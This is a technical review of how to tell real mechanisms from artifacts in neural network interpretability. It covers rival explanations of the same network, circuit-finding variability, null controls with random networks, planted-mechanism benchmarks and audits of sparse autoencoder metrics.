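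| Answer $c$ compared with $ab$ | Trace | Shared cosets | Score in the third account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Differs by a swap | 0 | 1 | −1 (two answers) or −2 (one) |
| Differs by a rotation | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Across the six answers, the trace and the third account's score have a correlation of 0.89. A researcher who compared this network's outputs with traces would therefore find good support for the claim that the network multiplies matrices, even though it never does.

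Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove how accurate a network is. For each network, they built an idealised copy that followed the account exactly. The copy's scores depend only on $\pi$, so a single run shows how far the right answer is ahead of the runner-up on every question. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever the lead was larger than this difference, the real network had to be right.

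For 100 networks trained on five items, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half of the 100, although the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. A similar proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

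The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their account, because the neurons used different values or some combinations were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the features that both earlier papers reported. Someone who checked only for those features would have concluded that all 100 networks worked the same way.

The third account also explains why the networks learned one $4\times4$ representation much more often than another of the same size, an observation by Chughtai and colleagues that the account was not designed for. A complete circuit of the kind Wu and colleagues describe needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

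### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn modular addition raise the same problem with a different kind of feature. They typically represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for some frequency $w$. Earlier researchers had found a network that seemed to add the two numbers' angles, as on a clock face, where three hours after ten is one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks with the same circles could instead take the midpoint between the two points and identify which slice of the disc, like a slice of pizza, contains it.

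The two algorithms give answer $c$ different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

On a twelve-hour face, $3+5$ and $1+7$ both make 8, and the clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. With the pizza algorithm, 3 and 5 are close together, so their midpoint is near the edge and the right answer scores 0.87. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which belongs to no slice, and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

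Zhong and colleagues turned this difference between the algorithms into a test they call distance irrelevance. They measure how much the scores of the right answers vary among pairs with the same $a-b$, then divide by how much they vary over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the score depends only on $a-b$, as in the pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 for a network with attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. A second test compares how sensitive the output is to each input. The two sensitivities should be equal under the pizza algorithm but generally not under the clock algorithm. Their measured similarity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the other.

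Fit alone would have been a poor guide to the network's algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, but the clock formula explained 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, the clock formula might have seemed like a good explanation with some noise.

Even this distinction is now disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the neurons for one frequency together. If the attention layer of the supposed clock network added angles, pairs with the same sum would reach the neurons as the same point on a circle. Instead, the inputs to the neurons filled a flat disc, as they did in the pizza network. The same was true in hundreds of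 newly trained networks. The researchers also prove that the clock pattern cannot arise at this stage if each neuron receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which is a good approximation in these networks. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm.

The disc is more direct evidence of what reaches the neurons than the outputs are, and it counts heavily against the clock account of the attention layer. But the two published networks still differ in how much their outputs depend on $a-b$, and a shared disc does not explain why. Whether this difference means they use two algorithms depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says that the two kinds of network differ at a low level but describes both as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for recovering a number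 from its remainders. The low-level and abstract descriptions could both be true, but a researcher would need the low-level one to predict which sums a network might get wrong if it lost some of its circles.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In these cases, somebody happened to think of a rival explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead used networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and looked for explanations that met the field's usual criteria. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass intervention tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

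An invented network shows how easily this happens. It should answer yes when exactly one of its inputs $x$ and $y$ is 1. It has four hidden units,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x),$$

$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

and answers yes if $\tfrac12h_1+\tfrac12h_2+\tfrac12h_3-h_4$ is more than $\tfrac14$. There are 16 ways to keep some of the units and delete the rest, and six of them leave every answer correct. Two of the six are minimal, in the sense that deleting anything further breaks them, and they have no unit in common. The circuit $\{h_1,h_2\}$ checks whether $x$ is on without $y$ or $y$ without $x$. The circuit $\{h_3,h_4\}$ checks whether at least one is on and then rules out both. It also has a second reading, as binary addition: add the two digits and subtract 2 if there is a carry.

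Each of these descriptions predicts all the network's outputs. Testing more inputs can't show which is right, since there are only four possible inputs. A researcher whose search always favoured units with equal weights would find $\{h_1,h_2\}$ in every run and could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism, although the intact network uses both circuits at once.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

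To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often look for a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They change a variable, translate the change back into an activation, and check that the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. How much a successful test proves depends on which mappings they allow.

With no restrictions on the mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, a researcher could find the carried one of school arithmetic in any network that adds correctly. The mapping extracts the two numbers from the activation, computes whether their last digits add up to more than 9, and labels the result "carry". To switch the carry on or off, it substitutes an activation that makes the later layers give an answer ten higher or lower. Because the mapping does the arithmetic, every test would succeed even if the network had never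 carried anything.

This trick needs three assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in the layer, so that the mapping can distinguish them. The network must give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs. The later layers must be able to produce every answer from enough different activations for the mapping to use a separate one for each combination of variables. These assumptions don't constrain how the network adds. A layer with random weights would also pass if the later layers had learned to give the right answers.

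Researchers can make the test harder to pass by allowing only simple mappings, such as single directions. Passing is then stronger evidence, but the test now assumes that the network stores its variables in that simple form, so a failure could mean only that the network stores them differently. Even with a single direction, the test can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as the patching experiments on GPT-2 showed.

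### Seven choices in one analysis

In practice, a researcher chooses a method and some settings and reports the circuit that results, rather than listing every circuit that fits a large network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on those choices. The study used GPT-2 and the task of completing sentences such as the one about Anna, Tom and the ball, and it varied seven things: the objective that guides the search, the ablation method, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of success, the cutoff for the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the seed, which selected the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

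Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the work was spread. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few components, mostly in late layers. Fixing the seed hardly reduced the disagreement, and fixing the measure of success reduced it only to 59.4%.

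The 73.2% figure exaggerates the problem because circuits of different sizes get different descriptions. When circuits were the same size and the statements mentioned only the layers, the disagreement was 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the circuits found by the search agreed more often than random ones, but only by 11.1 percentage points.

One objection is that the circuits may look different and still carry out the same computation. Mahale replies that the circuits did not succeed on the same examples. Their agreement, after allowing for chance, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This only partly answers the objection, because some of the measured disagreement is between circuits that a careful analyst would have rejected for getting half the examples wrong. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on the size of the circuit, and a third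 of the circuits had just ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The study also covers only one old model and one task.

### When one good explanation is enough

Many researchers would reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one that fits. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic research, which aims at safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks, from ambitious research, which aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. The reply is right for some pragmatic purposes. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a network's accuracy that is valid even if another description of the network also fits. If a detector reliably warns of some behaviour on the inputs where people use it, a second detector built on different units does not make it less useful.

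Removing an ability is harder because a researcher needs to know every circuit that is sufficient on its own. If someone found $\{h_1,h_2\}$ in the invented network and deleted both units, the network would still give the right answers through $h_3$ and $h_4$.

Predicting how a network will behave after a change also requires choosing between rival explanations, at least where their predictions differ. Zhong and colleagues had two networks that both answered every question correctly. When they left each network only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

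Agreement between analysts matters most directly in audits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale argues that such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one. He proposes accepting a claim only if it follows from a large share of the defensible analyses, such as 80% or 95%. The most common claim about GPT-2 followed from 41.1%. A claim that met the standard would be reliable, but not necessarily valid.

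## Checks that separate stable artifacts from real mechanisms

A claim that met Mahale's standard would still need a validity test. A useful check is one that a real mechanism would probably pass and the suspected artifact would probably fail.

In the invented example of five agreeing runs, a shared bias kept the odds that a unit was right at about 3.3 to 1, however many seeds the researcher added. Suppose the researcher now runs one check that 90% of right units pass and only 10% of wrong ones. If the unit passes, the odds become

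$$3.33\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of 97%. If it fails, the probability drops to 27%.

The 10% has to apply to the wrong units that remain after five runs, and nearly all of those come from the shared bias. A check that exposes chance findings but lets 90% of biased units through would leave the odds unchanged, just as a sixth seed would. Choosing a check therefore starts with guessing what could have produced the artifact.

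Passing a strict check is stronger evidence than failing it. If half of right units and 5% of wrong ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a unit is right by ten. A failure only roughly halves those odds, because half of the right units fail too.

### A dead salmon and 8,064 tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, separately for each of thousands of small volumes called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling.

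They then compared the photo periods with the rest periods in 8,064 voxels, using a threshold that noise alone would pass about once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Noise should produce about eight, and it tends to produce them in clusters because the researchers had smoothed the data, a routine step that blends each voxel with its neighbours. Neighbouring voxels therefore share errors, so their agreement is not independent evidence. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

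Korznikov and colleagues argue that random dictionaries get good probing scores partly because, among an SAE's tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Correcting for the number of tests helps with these chance matches, but not when a random network really does contain the information the researcher is looking for.

### Testing against random computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the salmon as a name for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that has no relevant mechanism. It proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Because a researcher infers an explanation from a limited sample of inputs and interventions, the explanation needs a measure of uncertainty. It should also do better on the trained network than an explanation produced by the same method does on a network that computes at random.

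To carry out the test, the researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes its value $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network. The next step is to make $B$ randomised copies of the network and repeat the whole analysis on each, including any search for the best layer or unit. If $T^{(b)}$ is the score on copy $b$, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

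For example, if 5 of 100 random copies score at least as high as the trained network, $\hat p$ is 6/101, or about 0.06. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who tests 12 layers has the salmon problem again. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would require at least 239 copies here.

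The paper applied the test to three probing tasks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on 100 randomised BERTs. For parts of speech, probes significantly beat the randomised baseline only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because a probe can use the consistent vector that each word has before any training, as with the single-word latents in random transformers. But a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model learned to compute what the probe detects.

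The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers add something about geography, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

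The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed. Other options are to shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained copy. Several of these need no retraining, so the computation required is rarely a good reason to skip them.

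*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls this a low bar, since a latent that mixes two learned features could also clear it.

### Inputs and interventions on which rivals disagree

Random networks can't be used to check whether a label names the wrong one of two coinciding properties. For that, the researcher needs inputs on which the two labels lead to different predictions. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs of wolves and snow, where the two properties have a correlation of 0.96, only eight pictures meet this requirement.

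Suppose a unit behaves as its correct label predicts nine times in ten. Each picture on which two rival labels disagree then shifts the odds between them by a factor of nine, and two pictures that favour the same label shift the odds by a factor of 81, if the unit's lapses are independent. A dozen such pictures provide more evidence than another thousand from the original source. The effort goes into writing down the rival labels first and then finding or making pictures that separate them. When nobody can think of a rival, inputs from an unrelated source are a reasonable substitute. They were enough to show that the label was wrong for the BERT neuron that seemed to represent the meaning of songs.

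An intervention can sometimes distinguish two explanations that agree on every input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. $A$ alone reproduces every output, and so does $B$ alone. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if the output depended on $B$ alone. The same intervention on $B$ rules out the explanation that uses only $A$, so only the circuit with both units survives. In a large network, it is hard to know which units to set.

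### Agreement across methods, disagreement across concepts

Campbell and Fiske gave psychologists a general way to look for artifacts without listing the possible ones in advance. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate, which is called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should correlate less than that, even when they use the same method, which is called discriminant validity.

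A classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike analysed in 1936. Its sense-of-humour subtest correlated more strongly with a comprehension test from an ordinary test of mental alertness (0.48) than with two other social subtests, for remembering names and faces (0.30) and for recognising mental states (0.31). The two lower correlations look like modest support on their own, but the comparison showed that the social subtests did not measure anything distinct.

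A convergent check on a network tests a unit with a method that has different weaknesses. For example, the GPT-2 direction that seemed to carry the position of a name worked when researchers patched the direction alone but failed when they patched the whole layer. A simple discriminant check is to give the scoring model a label that belongs to another latent. If the score barely falls, the scorer is relying on something other than the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data used for such scores and includes a control with shuffled explanations.

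Campbell and Fiske warn that methods are never fully independent. If two methods share a bias, all the correlations between them rise, including those that should be high. They therefore advise judging agreement about one trait by how far it exceeds agreement about different traits, not by its absolute level.

### Rivals that differ in one respect

A unit's effect is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a similar unit. Deleting a very active latent does more damage than deleting a less active one, regardless of what they represent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) therefore compared each latent that responds to a single token with five other latents from the same SAE, matched for activation strength and tested at the same places in the text. Deleting the single-token latents still did more damage, so activation strength did not fully explain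 the difference.

How much a comparison proves depends on the baseline. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) steered an astronomy model with directions from 15 SAE dictionaries. All 15 beat a random direction of the same length, but only two beat the difference between the average activations of two groups. That difference takes no SAE to compute, so against this stronger baseline most of the dictionaries look unnecessary. Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a single run could have made the dictionaries look either useful or unnecessary.

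Matching a random baseline to a trained SAE is also difficult. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary that had nearly the same average number of active latents, about 123 against 128. But a typical input activated only 50 of the random dictionary's latents, and 11% of them never activated in the calibration sample. Part of the random dictionary's poor performance could come from this difference in activation patterns rather than from its lack of training.

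### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned several of these ideas into formal tests and applied them to six published circuits. Four came from trained transformers. One continues repeated sequences (induction), one identifies indirect objects, one predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and one completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two came from networks built to run a known program.

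Three of the tests ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The tolerance allowed the circuit to win on 40% to 60% of examples.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one. To find out what a useless one looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and deleted connections from those.

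| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built circuits passed every test, which is some evidence that real circuits can pass. The other circuits' failures are weaker evidence against them than they look, because the tests are so strict that a largely correct circuit could fail all three. Passes are also limited evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, and this is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. A circuit with large errors could also pass the equivalence test, as long as it did better than the model as often as it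 did worse.

Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the indirect-object and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the model, and the other two did better than random circuits 30% as large. In the second, removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So none of the four is an arbitrary piece of the network. But random paths are easy to outperform, and doing so does not show that a circuit is the only one or the best one.

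The minimality results are more useful in practice because they identify specific connections that a circuit doesn't need. The researchers could delete about half the connections in the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little loss. An explanation of what each connection contributes would have included many that contribute almost nothing.

Shi and colleagues found that, for the same two circuits, deleting the entire model did less damage than deleting only the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set the activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from deleting a circuit is not enough to judge it.

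### Planted mechanisms

The two circuits that passed every test came from *Tracr* (2023), a tool that compiles a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the researcher wrote the program, the researcher knows the right explanation, and a method that returns a different one has failed.

However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that these networks, unlike trained ones, never store several features in overlapping directions. A method could do well on compiled networks just by detecting which parts are nonzero. *InterpBench* instead offers 86 transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a known circuit. During training, the researchers swap a component's value between two inputs and reward the network for giving the answer the known algorithm would give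 after the same swap.

That alone is not enough, because components outside the circuit can still contribute to the output if their values are left unchanged. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values of those components and penalise any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks. On 16 of the models, they showed that one automatic circuit finder was better than another ($p\approx0.0004$), which had been much less clear on circuits found by hand.

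For SAEs, the counterpart is a planted dictionary, which *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses to generate activations. It draws correlated random numbers to decide which features are active, then switches off any feature whose parent is inactive, so "dog" can't be active without "animal". It gives the remaining features random strengths and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths. No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. One design, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, improved its reconstruction by fitting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. On real activations, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

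*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) tested its measure, a count of the latents that matter causally, with both a null control and a planted dictionary. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one raised the count from 328 to 3,040. On artificial data with 50 planted causal directions, the method recovered none of them in 24 runs. The paper therefore claims only that the measure counts latents whose activity has consequences, not that it finds the directions the network uses.

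Tests on planted mechanisms are more informative when a method fails than when it passes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because, like other artificial data for SAEs, it satisfies the SAE's own assumptions. *InterpBench* networks each perform one simple task and were trained to respond cleanly to swaps, which may make methods that search by swapping look better than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of sound methods and 60% of flawed ones pass such a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is sound by about 1.6, while a failure divides them by eight. A real network may also solve the task in a way that nobody would think to plant.

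### Predictions fixed in advance

All of these checks are weaker evidence if the researcher can adjust them after seeing the results. Twenty independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. In the astronomy study, stronger steering raised even the random direction's success rate from 13.4% to 48%. The researchers had fixed the strength beforehand, so they could not report whichever strength made the dictionaries look best.

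A good advance rule also states which results would count against the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* committed to keeping its title only if the SAE was clearly ahead of the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the two were indistinguishable on 8 or more, it would describe its contribution as a way of weighting rare latents. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction with its outcome, including failures, and keeps a third category for predictions it could not settle with its instruments. It also trained networks from three reserved seeds, and nobody has evaluated those networks yet. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that such thresholds are useful because a claim that misses its threshold has failed, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

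The inputs must also be new. Li developed the test of matched latents on one combination of model and layer, and fixed the comparisons before moving to the other combinations. The comparison of names failed, and Li still reported it.

Even a prediction made in advance can be uninformative if the rival explanation makes it too, as happened with the changes Stander and colleagues made to their networks.

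### Checking the checks

Checks are measurements, so they can also be unreliable or invalid. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench, the field's standard collection of tests for SAEs. It tests how much six of SAEBench's measures vary when nothing changes, whether they track the truth when it is known, and whether they improve as an SAE trains.

Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR starts from a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and records how much of the bias disappears. TPP deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions still work. Both are sensible ideas, and TPP is a discriminant test in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

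To measure repeat noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. With the most repeatable measures, a difference of about 0.01 between two SAEs is enough to distinguish them from noise. With TPP at ten deleted latents, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, which is more than the average score of 0.025.

Tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench measured whether TPP and SCR scores track how well an SAE's directions match the planted ones. At ten latents, the correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. At 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. SCR at ten latents also ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. During training on real activations, both scores at 500 latents fell, as if training were making the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends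 against using either metric.

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few latents, did much better. A version with 113 tasks was the most reliable measure in the audit, and on planted features within the SAE's reach, probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the truth. But when Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction, the probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automatic label score didn't change either. Both measures depend only on when latents are active, so they can support a response claim or an information claim, but not a claim about what a latent does to the output. The score on a test that edits facts by changing latents did fall, from 0.697 to 0.290.

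The suite also cannot settle comparisons between similar SAEs, which are the ones researchers rely on most often. Four variants of one SAE design were each trained from three seeds, and on several measures a different variant scored best for each seed.

The audit's result for SCR depends partly on what the planted features are like. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between SCR and the ground truth at ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The decline during training is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the planted features.

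A faulty check can also reject something real. Bal tested whether steering with a latent switched on the matching feature in a toy model, and in one case measured an effect of exactly zero. The latent's direction was nearly opposite to the feature's, so the code had steered the wrong way, into a region where the output is always zero. To guard against this kind of mistake, Li included a copy of an SAE with its latents reordered and rescaled so that it computes the same thing. A sound test must pass this copy. A second copy keeps every decoder direction but attaches the wrong encoder to each, so comparing only decoder directions would not distinguish it from the original.

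Cutoffs can make results unstable even when the true features are known. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries from three seeds on planted features. At a standard similarity threshold, 55% of the features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered" depending on the seed, while the average similarity changed by at most 0.0054. Reporting the similarities themselves would have avoided most of that instability.

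Two checks as good as the one in the invented example would raise the odds from 3.3:1 to 270:1, but only if wrong units that pass the first check are no more likely than other wrong units to pass the second. The last column of the table is therefore the one to use when choosing a second check.

| Check | Error it detects | Documented case it would have caught | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
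| Null control with a statistical test | Findings that need no learning | Readable latents in random transformers | Wrong labels for units the network did learn |
| Inputs that separate properties | A label for something that merely coincides | BERT's "song meanings" neuron | Properties nobody thought to separate |
| Convergent and discriminant comparison | Effects peculiar to one method | GPT-2 direction that failed when researchers patched the whole layer | Biases the methods share |
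| Matched rival units | Effects that any similar unit would have | GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by label, mostly no better than random ones | A better explanation missing from the comparison |
| Minimality test for circuits | Parts that do nothing | Later-year circuit with half its connections unneeded | A second circuit that does the same job |
| Planted mechanism | Methods that fail even on simple known cases | SAEs that rebuilt data well but missed nine in ten directions | Errors that arise only in trained networks |
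| Predictions fixed before new inputs | Labels and thresholds fitted to the results | "Days of the week" neuron inactive on "Thursday" | Rivals that make the same predictions |
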